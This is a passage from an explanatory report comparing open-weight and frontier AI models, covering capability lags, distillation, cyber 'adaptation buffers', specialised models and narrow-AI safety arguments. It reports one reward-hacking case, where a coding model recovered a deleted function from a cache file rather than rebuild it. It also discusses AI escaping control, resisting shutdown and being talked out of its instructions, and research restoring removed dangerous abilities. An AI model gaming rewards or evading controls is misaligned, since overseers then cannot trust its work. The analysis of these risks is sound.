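| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 to 93 days within a month of its release, because the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. An average over many days, such as Epoch's, includes this growth, which a figure for the day of release leaves out.

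The choice of benchmark matters more. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Nearly every strong model now answers about 90% of these questions correctly, so the test can't show much of a gap between them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

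Another advantage of PortBench is that developers cannot prepare their models for it. With a public benchmark, they can train a model on closely similar tasks, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. Training on similar tasks may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its set in advance.

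Cloutier and colleagues similarly preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, even though K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they selected. They put this down partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Epoch's test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture gives some idea of the lag when models haven't been tuned much for the task, since few developers are likely to have trained for it. Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind.

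All these estimates also leave out unreleased frontier models. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They assumed that training of Anthropic's more recent Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. If a company has a capability for almost four months before anyone outside can use it, a measured lag of six months means that open-weight models are nearly ten months behind the capability's first appearance.

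Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models caught up in about half the time in each era as in the one before. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model in the second era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the third. However, three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which model starts each one. By Epoch's measure, the average lag was three months from 2023 to October 2025 and slightly longer in early 2026. The lag in cyber capability fell between 2025 and mid-2026 and has changed little since.

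For safety decisions, a lag of five to eight months seems a better assumption than Raschka's two or three. The tests that developers could not easily prepare for mostly give lags in that range, and these tests are closer to real work than exam questions are.

### How much of this is distillation?

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Reuters also reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, and that two people familiar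 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much distillation contributes. Training compute offers a rough check. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Even if better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year, cutting it to an eleventh should have taken about 2.2 years.

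Something besides the usual progress in efficiency must account for the rest, and distillation is an obvious candidate. The comparison is consistent with the American account but doesn't prove it. Moonshot could also have learned from published research or tuned its model to the benchmarks in the index, and the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, may be wrong.

The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests otherwise. Moonshot published its weights 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model with an equal score. To use Fable's outputs, Moonshot would have had to collect them, train on them, test the result and release it in that time. That is enough time for a last round of post-training, but hardly for building the whole model. Moonshot must already have had a strong model to start from, though it could have used the outputs of older American models to make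 it.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a broader process, in which a frontier developer makes a research advance and others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. Distillation speeds this up, but competitors also learn a lot just from seeing that a new kind of model is possible. Frontier developers could lengthen the lag by restricting who sees their models' outputs, but this would gain much less time if competitors catch up mainly through ideas rather than distillation.

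### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, called the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued that society should use this time to prepare, because falling costs will eventually put most capabilities within reach of many people. AISI makes the same point about cyber security. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar models without the safeguards.

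Suppose a frontier developer releases a closed model in January that can do something no earlier model could, such as break into a typical company network by itself. If later models follow the lags measured so far, the capability would spread roughly like this:

| Date | Who has the capability |
|---|---|
| September of the previous year | The developer, if it finishes training about 114 days before release |
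| January | Customers of the closed model, with the developer's safeguards |
| May to September | Anyone who can run a large open-weight model, with safeguards they can remove |
| July to the following January | Anyone with a top-of-the-range gaming card |
| January, two years after release | Anyone who can spend a ninth of the original training cost on a new model |

The earlier someone learns about the capability, the longer their buffer before open-weight models catch up. Software companies have 8 to 12 months if the developer tells them in September, and 4 to 8 months if they find out from the public release.

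A few months is enough for some defences. A software company can use the closed model to search its own code, fix what it finds and send out an update. But the fix can also help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how Epoch gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a fix in this way from when it is published until users install it, so a longer capability lag would have delayed the problem but only faster updates would remove it.

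Other defences take years. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, AI risk expert Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A hospital that replaces its computerised equipment at a steady rate over ten years would replace 5% of its machines during a six-month buffer, or 10% if the buffer were twice as long. It could disconnect the most vulnerable machines or put extra protection around them in the meantime, but the rest of the old equipment would still be in use when the capability spreads.

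Autumn 2026 was an early test of what happens when a buffer ends. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had caused alarm in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he saw little public sign of harm, and wrote that an accidental release of Mythos itself would have been more of an acceleration than a step change. "Black October" followed, with a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software and more reported hacks. At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

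These events support parts of both views. Many of the disclosures came with fixes, which is how defenders are supposed to use the buffer, and public infrastructure had not collapsed. But Lambert also cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, so the buffer had not been long enough for them to prepare comfortably. It is also unclear how much of the hacking involved open-weight models, since attackers can misuse closed ones too.

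Defenders also have to prepare for several new capabilities at once. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that since late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a model every 51 days on average, or three or four in a six-month buffer. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a June model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Software companies may be able to keep up by searching their code again with each new model. A hospital that needs ten years to replace its equipment has to start replacing it based on forecasts, long before any model has the predicted capabilities.

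## When a specialised model does better than a general one

The short lag between closed and open-weight models makes specialised models much easier to build. A company can download a general model that is a few months behind the frontier and train it further on one kind of work. Some of these models match or narrowly beat frontier models at that work, usually at a much lower price. The lead may not last, because the next general model can be better at the same work without special training.

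### How companies make a specialised model

The company first chooses a base model. It can test candidates on its own material, as Cursor did with its code, and compare how much they cost to run.

The company building a specialised model then needs records of the work. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, used past conversations between customers and its AI agent, Fin, and data on which ones had solved the customer's problem. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, used no customer data for Tenet, a legal model introduced in August 2026. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 practice tasks built from public legal data, experts' work and synthetic material. Each task has a short request like one from a law-firm partner, a folder of documents, and a marking scheme with an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria.

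The simplest training method is supervised post-training, which means fine-tuning on examples of good work. The model being trained can produce these examples itself. Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models, had Kimi K2.6 attempt a set of legal tasks, kept the attempts that met the marking criteria, and trained the same model on those.

Reinforcement learning suits work that a company can mark but cannot easily demonstrate. For Tenet, the model made eight attempts at each task and another model marked them. The training made attempts with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. An attempt marked 70 therefore became more likely if the eight attempts averaged 60, but less likely if they averaged 80.

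Harvey also scales these differences by how much the marks vary, and marks near-ties again to limit the effect of random marking errors. Cursor leaves out the scaling because it would exaggerate trivial differences between attempts that were all correct.

A model can also earn rewards without doing the intended work. In one kind of exercise for Composer 2.5, Cursor rewarded the model for rebuilding features that had been deleted from a program. The model once recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file instead of rebuilding it.

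Either kind of training can change all the model's parameters or only a small add-on. The usual add-on is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a table of original weights, W, as it is and learns two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 weights, or 3% as many. Training B and A takes much less memory than training W, and a company can keep several add-ons for the same base model.

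Harvey trained Kimi K3 using LoRA with a rank of 64, but the model is so large that training still took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. That is around 216,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Some companies do far more training of their own. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5 went to Cursor's additional training.

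Finally, the company tests the model on tasks that it kept out of training. According to OpenAI, Intercom first tries a new model on transcripts of past conversations, then runs live A/B tests in which some customers get the old model and others get the new one. A live test gives better evidence because a transcript cannot show how the customer would have replied to a different answer.

### The case for small models inside agents

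Kimi K3 is very large, but a specialised model can be much smaller. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models are good enough for most of the calls an agent makes. The paper defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and runs fast enough there for one user. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

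One argument for specialised models is that an agent's software usually sends its model the same few kinds of request, such as picking a date out of an email or choosing which database to search. A small model fine-tuned for those requests should be enough, because the agent never uses most of what a general model can do.

The usual objection to specialised models is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, and so does better even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that the studies behind this claim leave out fine-tuning, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps. But some model has to choose the right steps, which may be the hardest part of the job. Belcak and colleagues partly accept this, and recommend using a large model sparingly where an agent needs general reasoning.

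A small model that is almost as reliable as a large one on each call can make a much less reliable agent, because errors compound over many calls. If an agent makes 50 calls and each one succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 61% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. At 99.9% per call, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

Belcak and colleagues also claim that small models are already capable enough. They cite Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Many of their examples come from the small models' own developers, and the large models in these comparisons are now far behind the frontier. The examples still show that a small model can do a narrow job that once needed a frontier model.

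The economic argument for specialised models is that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. This comparison is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion active parameters, does only about 4.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the 7-billion-parameter model.

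The servers running a specialised model may also sit idle more often, which raises the cost per token. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per token as a large one when both servers are fully busy. If the small model's server is busy 5% of the time and the large model's server 60%, the small model costs 1.2 times as much per token as the large one. Belcak and colleagues call this objection valid and consider the question open.

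Another premise is that small models are easier to adapt. A company can fine-tune one in a few GPU-hours and have a new behaviour ready the next day. It can also train the model to use a single output format, which matters if another program has to read the answer. This is a weaker reason to specialise, because software can force a general model to answer in a fixed format too. Harvey did this when it tested Tenet on a set of short legal questions.

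The remaining premises are that an agent can use a different model for each step, and that every call leaves a record that can be used to train a replacement model. The records are only useful if the company is allowed to keep them and train on them. A hospital's agent, for example, might handle thousands of suitable cases a day that nobody has permission to use for training.

Belcak and colleagues turn this into a procedure for replacing a large model. For an insurer whose agent processes claims, it would go roughly as follows:

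1. Record the agent's calls to its model, apart from its conversations with people, and store them securely.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal and confidential details.
3. Group similar calls with clustering software, which might find that many of them extract repair costs from invoices.
4. Choose one or more small models for each group, according to their abilities, licences and memory needs.
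5. Fine-tune each model on its group of examples, with LoRA if money is short, or train it to imitate the large model's answers.
6. Retrain the small models and the router with new records as the work changes.

The procedure has no separate step for testing each replacement against the large model before the switch. The insurer would need one, because a model trained to imitate another model's answers also learns its mistakes.

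Most agents still use large models despite the case for small ones. Belcak and colleagues attribute this to heavy investment in central data centres, a focus on general benchmarks, and a lack of publicity for small models. A simpler reason is that replacing one model with several creates work, and the saving may be too small to justify it.

Intercom's product, Fin, supports part of the argument. It now uses nine specialised models, including one that detects the customer's language, one that decides when to involve a human, and a 14-billion-parameter summariser. But Intercom says the summariser reduces costs by only 12.5% compared with frontier models, and the model that writes the answers is much larger than any model Belcak and colleagues would call small.

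### Three results from 2026

The best-known specialised models of 2026 are large, so they are evidence for specialisation rather than for small models. In the tests below, each came within a few points of a frontier model and cost much less. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, ran one of the tests.

| Specialised model | Who ran the test | Its result | General models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
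| Fin Apex 1.0 | Intercom, its developer | 73.1% of issues resolved | 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | About a fifth |
| Composer 2.5 | Artificial Analysis | 63 on a coding index | 67 for Claude Opus 4.7, 65 for GPT-5.5 | $0.44 a task, against $4.14 for Opus |
| Kimi K2.6 with legal post-training | Fireworks, which sells such training | 15 of 100 tasks passed | 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 | $84 for all tasks, against $954 |

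Fin Apex writes the answers in Intercom's customer-service agent. Intercom gave VentureBeat its results and the model's rough size, "hundreds of billions of parameters", but not the name of its base model. An issue counts as resolved if the agent deals with it fully without a human having to step in. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) gives the lead over the general models as 2.8%, which is the same two percentage points divided by 71.1.

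At 2 million conversations a week, two percentage points would mean 40,000 more resolved issues for Intercom each week. It charges $0.99 for each one, so its revenue would rise by about $2 million a year. That is probably less than it pays its AI team of about 60 people, which suggests that the lower running cost is the stronger reason to have the model.

Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports a bigger improvement at one large gaming company, where the resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. But Apex replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0, which was already an old model, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 is a better guide to the benefit of specialisation, even though Intercom ran it.

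How much Cursor's Composer 2 improves on its base model, Kimi K2.5, depends on the test. Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' real work, with short and often vague requests. Post-training raised the score on it from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, just below GPT-5.4's 63.9%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, had reported 73.0% for the base model, but Cursor measured 65.1% when it ran that model in its own software.

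The Artificial Analysis result for Composer 2.5 is better evidence, because Cursor neither wrote nor marked the tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat Composer 2.5 only at high reasoning settings in their own developers' software, and did worse than it at lower settings or inside Cursor. Composer 2.5 is weaker on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where Handy AI lists its score as 69.3%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5.

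The legal test has the smallest margin. It uses Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Supervised post-training raised Kimi K2.6 from 11 passes to 15, one more than Claude Opus 4.7. If the two Kimi runs were independent, the standard error of the four-task difference would be nearly five tasks, so chance could easily explain the gain. Opus met more of the individual criteria on average, at 91.1% against Kimi's 87.6%.

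The difference in cost is much clearer. Each pass cost $5.60 with the post-trained model and $68 with Opus. But both models failed about 85 of the 100 tasks, and a law firm wouldn't know which ones without checking all 100. If a lawyer charging $300 an hour spent an hour on each task, checking would cost $30,000, and saving $870 on the model would hardly matter.

Tenet was a more ambitious attempt, built on the newer Kimi K3. Fireworks, which trained it with Harvey, reports that it passed 19.7% of LAB tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 10.8% for the base model, at almost the same cost per task. That put Tenet second on LAB. It came first on Harvey's separate contracts test, but its two-point gain over Kimi K3 there is only one task out of 50.

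Fireworks also says the improvement carried over to tests Tenet had not seen in training. On one of these, APEX Agents, the score rose from 58.8% to 74.0%. But Harvey found that Kimi K3 without any legal training scored 67.5% when it ran in Harvey's software, so more than half of the improvement came from the software around the model.

### General models have overtaken specialised ones before

In March 2023, *BloombergGPT* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) described a language model with 50.6 billion parameters that Bloomberg had trained from scratch with a large amount of financial text. Training it took about 55% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's general model from 2020. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the Bloomberg model's published results with those of GPT-4, which had no special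 financial training.

GPT-4 scored 88 against BloombergGPT's 75 at judging the sentiment of financial posts and news, and 86 against 82 at classifying headlines. On questions that required calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT scored higher only at finding the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, by 61 to 57.

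Much smaller models beat both of them at some of these tasks. BERT, an older language model, scored 95 on headlines after fine-tuning. A simple statistical model scored 83 at finding names after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general text. Narrow training can therefore work very well on material that closely resembles the training examples and fail badly on other material.

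Something similar happened in medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 against specialised models such as Google's Med-PaLM 2. For each exam question, they put similar questions with worked solutions into the prompt, then shuffled the answer choices over several attempts and took the most consistent answer. With these methods, GPT-4 set new records on all nine sets of medical questions and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised method on questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

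The Microsoft researchers used medical training questions as examples in GPT-4's prompt, without changing any of the model's parameters. Their result shows that specialist data is sometimes more useful in a prompt than in fine-tuning. Exam questions are also easier for a general model than hospital records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that specialised models with 345 million parameters did substantially better on clinical notes than much larger models given only examples in the prompt.

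More recent medical evidence mostly favours general models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because their developers had started from outdated base models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) found that general models also did better than two products doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

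*Nature Medicine* published that study in June 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the best general model scored 97.4% on licensing questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence. Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the general models may have seen these questions in training. The researchers therefore added 100 questions from doctors' real queries. Doctors who did not know which system had written each answer again preferred the general models. OpenEvidence did better in a later study, but the company had helped to collect the data and had paid the doctors who judged the answers.

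The main change since 2023 is that a specialised model can start from an open-weight model close to the frontier. Bloomberg had to build general abilities into its model itself, whereas Harvey got them from Kimi K3. Companies can also now train a model on whole jobs with reinforcement learning, instead of only on text about the subject. Both changes make specialised models better, but the next general model can still overtake them.

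According to Kimi, the pass rate in a version of Harvey's benchmark run by Artificial Analysis rose from 0% for Kimi K2.6 to 26.7% for Kimi K3, so a new base model made more difference than either round of legal post-training. By November, in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of the tasks, the open-weight Muse Spark Open 25.0% and Kimi K3 12.9%. Tenet was not ranked, but if it kept its August proportional lead over Kimi K3, it would score about 24%, roughly level with general models that had no legal post-training from Harvey.

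In the same ranking, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best models overall, passed only 5.0% of the tasks. Even a company that never trains a model should therefore test several on its own work rather than simply buy the strongest general one, because a cheaper or less famous model may do better.

In finance, a specialised model may add little to a cheap general one. In an archived test of financial agents by Vals AI, the specialised Ling 3.0 Flash Fin scored 54.9% at $0.04 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash, a general model, scored 56.3% at $0.07. The case for specialisation looks much stronger if Ling is compared only with Claude Fable 5, which also scored 56.3% but cost $8.06 per test.

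A specialised model is most likely to keep its advantage if its owner can regularly build a new version. Intercom told VentureBeat that it plans to change base models over time, and it credits part of the improvement in Apex 2.0 to a stronger base. Intercom can reuse its records of which answers solved customers' problems each time it changes the base, but not the old model's parameters.

### What a router saves

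A company does not have to choose one model for everything. A router can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model. Suppose the cheap model costs $0.10 per request and the frontier model $10, and the router sends 80% of requests to the cheap one. The average cost is

0.8 × $0.10 + 0.2 × $10 = $2.08

This is 79% less than sending everything to the frontier model. The frontier model still accounts for $2 of the $2.08, so making the cheap model free would save only another eight cents. Giving the cheap model half of the requests that still go to the frontier model would bring the average down to $1.09. The company therefore saves more with a specialised model that can handle harder requests than with a cheaper one.

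Routing mistakes reduce the saving. If the cheap model fails on 5% of its requests and the company repeats those with the frontier model, the average cost rises to $2.48. The company may also have to pay to find the failures, and a wrong answer that nobody notices could cost far more than $10.

Fireworks tested a similar arrangement on the 100 legal tasks. An open-weight model, GLM 5.1, did most of the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when unsure, which happened an average of 0.83 times per task. The pair passed 18 tasks for $368, compared with 12 for $121 with GLM alone and 14 for $954 with Opus alone. Adding Opus accounted for two-thirds of the pair's cost, including the extra work GLM did after getting advice. The lead over Opus alone is again only four tasks, but the result suggests that using a frontier model for occasional advice can produce better results at lower cost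 than using it for all the work.

Routing can greatly reduce a frontier developer's income even if the developer's share of the spending stays high. In the invented example, a customer with 100 requests used to pay the developer $1,000 and now pays it $200. The developer recovers the lost income only if the customer makes five times as many requests. Growth of this kind may be happening at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In a statement quoted by the investor Tunguz, Coinbase said that routing had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, so Anthropic lost even the hard requests.

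## Whether specialised models are safer

Companies choose specialised models mainly for their price, but some researchers and developers also expect them to be safer than general ones. A model that can only read X-rays cannot write scam emails or break into a bank's network. Most of the specialised models that companies build today start from a general model and keep many of its abilities, so this argument is much weaker for them.

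### The case for narrow AI

A system with few abilities has few ways to cause harm. If it cannot act on its own, a person has to act on its output before anyone gets hurt. If its work ends with each answer, it has no lasting goal that might lead it to deceive people or resist shutdown.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that specialised systems would be safer mostly because they would lack lasting goals. Earlier writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) had mostly imagined a single agent with its own aims. Drexler instead pictured a large collection of services, many of which would do a bounded task and stop. His main example is a superhuman translator, which might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry but would be rewarded in training only for turning one text into another. A product with one stable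 purpose is also easier to test before release.

Drexler was therefore not asking for systems with little knowledge, and he expected the services together to do everything a general agent could. He listed AI helping bad actors among the risks, but his case is mainly about AI that escapes human control, and much less about people who misuse AI that works as intended.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the human level. He wants society to stop short of that combination and build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. One example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go but lacks generality. He thinks systems with two of the properties would still need careful management, though they would be dangerous in a different way from systems with all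 three.

Aguirre would write this into law. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would be exempt from the strictest rules. Aguirre admits that the properties are hard to separate, because pushing one very far tends to increase the others.

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman announced a Microsoft team that would aim for superhuman systems in particular fields, such as medicine (Suleyman, 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). He argued that these would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than an unlimited, highly autonomous system. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But Suleyman acknowledged that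 competitors with less safe models might be able to move faster.

The main objection to relying on narrow AI is that customers want results more than advice, so systems that act will replace systems that only inform. Gwern Branwen made this argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. For example, if a person's checks take up half the time in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, and the owner has more reason to remove them.

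Branwen added that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and when to look something up. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as developers train models to be more effective, the models tend to behave more like agents, whether or not the developers want that.

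What Microsoft did over the next year fits the prediction about competition fairly well. By August 2026 its superintelligence team was building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the company pre-trained a new base model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, nearly 70 times what Harvey used to train Tenet, though the chip types differed. In November Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) described the mission as keeping every customer "at the frontier of capability". Microsoft's products are still specialised, but the company now also builds the kind of general model they were meant to make less necessary.

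These points show that companies may not stick to narrow tools, not that such tools are unsafe. The objection is also more about autonomy than generality. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, works only on software but carries out long programming jobs by itself. The label "specialised" describes only a model's generality, which is one of Aguirre's three properties.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

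People call a model narrow when it can do only one thing, when its owner uses it for only one thing, or when something stops it from doing anything else. These three cases have very different implications for safety.

| Meaning | Example | What keeps it narrow | What someone who copied the weights would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ability | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Its design and training data | A predictor of protein structures |
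| Narrow use | A general model that a law firm uses only for contracts | The firm's choice | A general model |
| Restriction | A general model that customers can reach only through a shop's help page | Filters, instructions and the surrounding software | A general model, perhaps with changed habits |

The arguments that specialised models are safer because their abilities are limited apply fully only to models like AlphaFold. Composer 2.5, Tenet and Intercom's customer-service model Fin Apex all began as much broader open-weight models. Even Suleyman's example of narrow medical AI, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, depends on a general model. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, on which he says doctors reach about 20% at most. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), the system has a language model play a panel of doctors,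 and its best result used OpenAI's general-purpose o3.

Post-training could in principle erase the abilities that a specialised model doesn't need. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) looked for this in models small enough to examine in detail. Fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" over the existing abilities. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, a little more training on a related task quickly brought it back. The experiments don't prove that the same happens in a trillion-parameter model, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model has lost an ability because it no longer displays it.

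LoRA specialises a model by training an add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has both parts can leave out the add-on and get the general model back exactly. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) also found that models trained with LoRA kept more of their other abilities than models that had all their weights trained.

If the base model is open-weight, a criminal can download it and has little need for the specialised version. The specialised model therefore adds to the risk of misuse only if its training improved a dangerous skill or weakened a safeguard. A separate risk is that the owner and its customers will give a supposedly narrow model access to their records and money without preparing for everything else it can do.

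Restriction can deal with much of that problem, depending on where the company applies it. Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to discuss only deliveries and sets its payment software to reject refunds above $50. A customer may be able to talk the model out of the instruction, because following it depends on the model's behaviour. Even if the customer also persuades the model to issue a $10,000 refund, the software will reject it. Drexler's argument depends on limits like the one in the payment software, which control the information and resources a service can reach.

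Specialisation can also reduce ordinary mistakes. VentureBeat reports a claim by Intercom, the developer of Fin Apex, that the model produces 65% fewer hallucinations, or invented statements, than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure is plausible for a model trained on so many customer conversations, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to somebody trying to misuse it.

### Biological design models

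Biological design models are a good test of the case for narrow AI because they have only one kind of ability. They learn from DNA or protein sequences, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines and better enzymes. Most cannot hold a conversation or take actions, so they are about as far from Aguirre's dangerous combination as a modern AI model can be. Yet some of the same abilities could also help a person with harmful aims.

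RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 biological AI tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the group that most needed attention, and 8 of those were fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites these results and a survey that found only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the defences, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some of this software, then worked with its suppliers on an update that caught far more of them. They did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins.

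These assessments measure what a tool might contribute to misuse, not how often anyone has misused one. Turning a design into a working weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The results show that some narrow models could contribute to widespread harm, but they don't show how likely that harm is.

A model's generality is the range of subjects it can handle, but a catastrophe may require great ability in only one. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes between language models, which may make existing knowledge available to more people, and biological design tools, which may increase the harm an expert could do. A test of general ability would rank the language model far above the design tool and would not detect the added harm the design tool makes possible.

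Training compute can mislead in the same way. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He would base most regulation on general capability, but would put an expert virology system in a stricter category even if it were narrow and passive.

A similar case in cyber security is Microsoft AI's specialised MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which the company says does better than GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft offers the model for defence, but its lower cost, normally the best reason to specialise, also makes it cheaper for attackers to find flaws.

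Developers can instead leave a dangerous subject out of a general model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons when training language models with 6.9 billion parameters, with little effect on the models' other abilities. The models stayed weak in that area even after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, though they could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

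The same approach has looked less robust in Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. A broad model trained without carefully chosen dangerous data may therefore be safer than a narrow model of a dangerous subject, but it needs testing against people who try to restore what was left out.

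### What post-training does to safe behaviour

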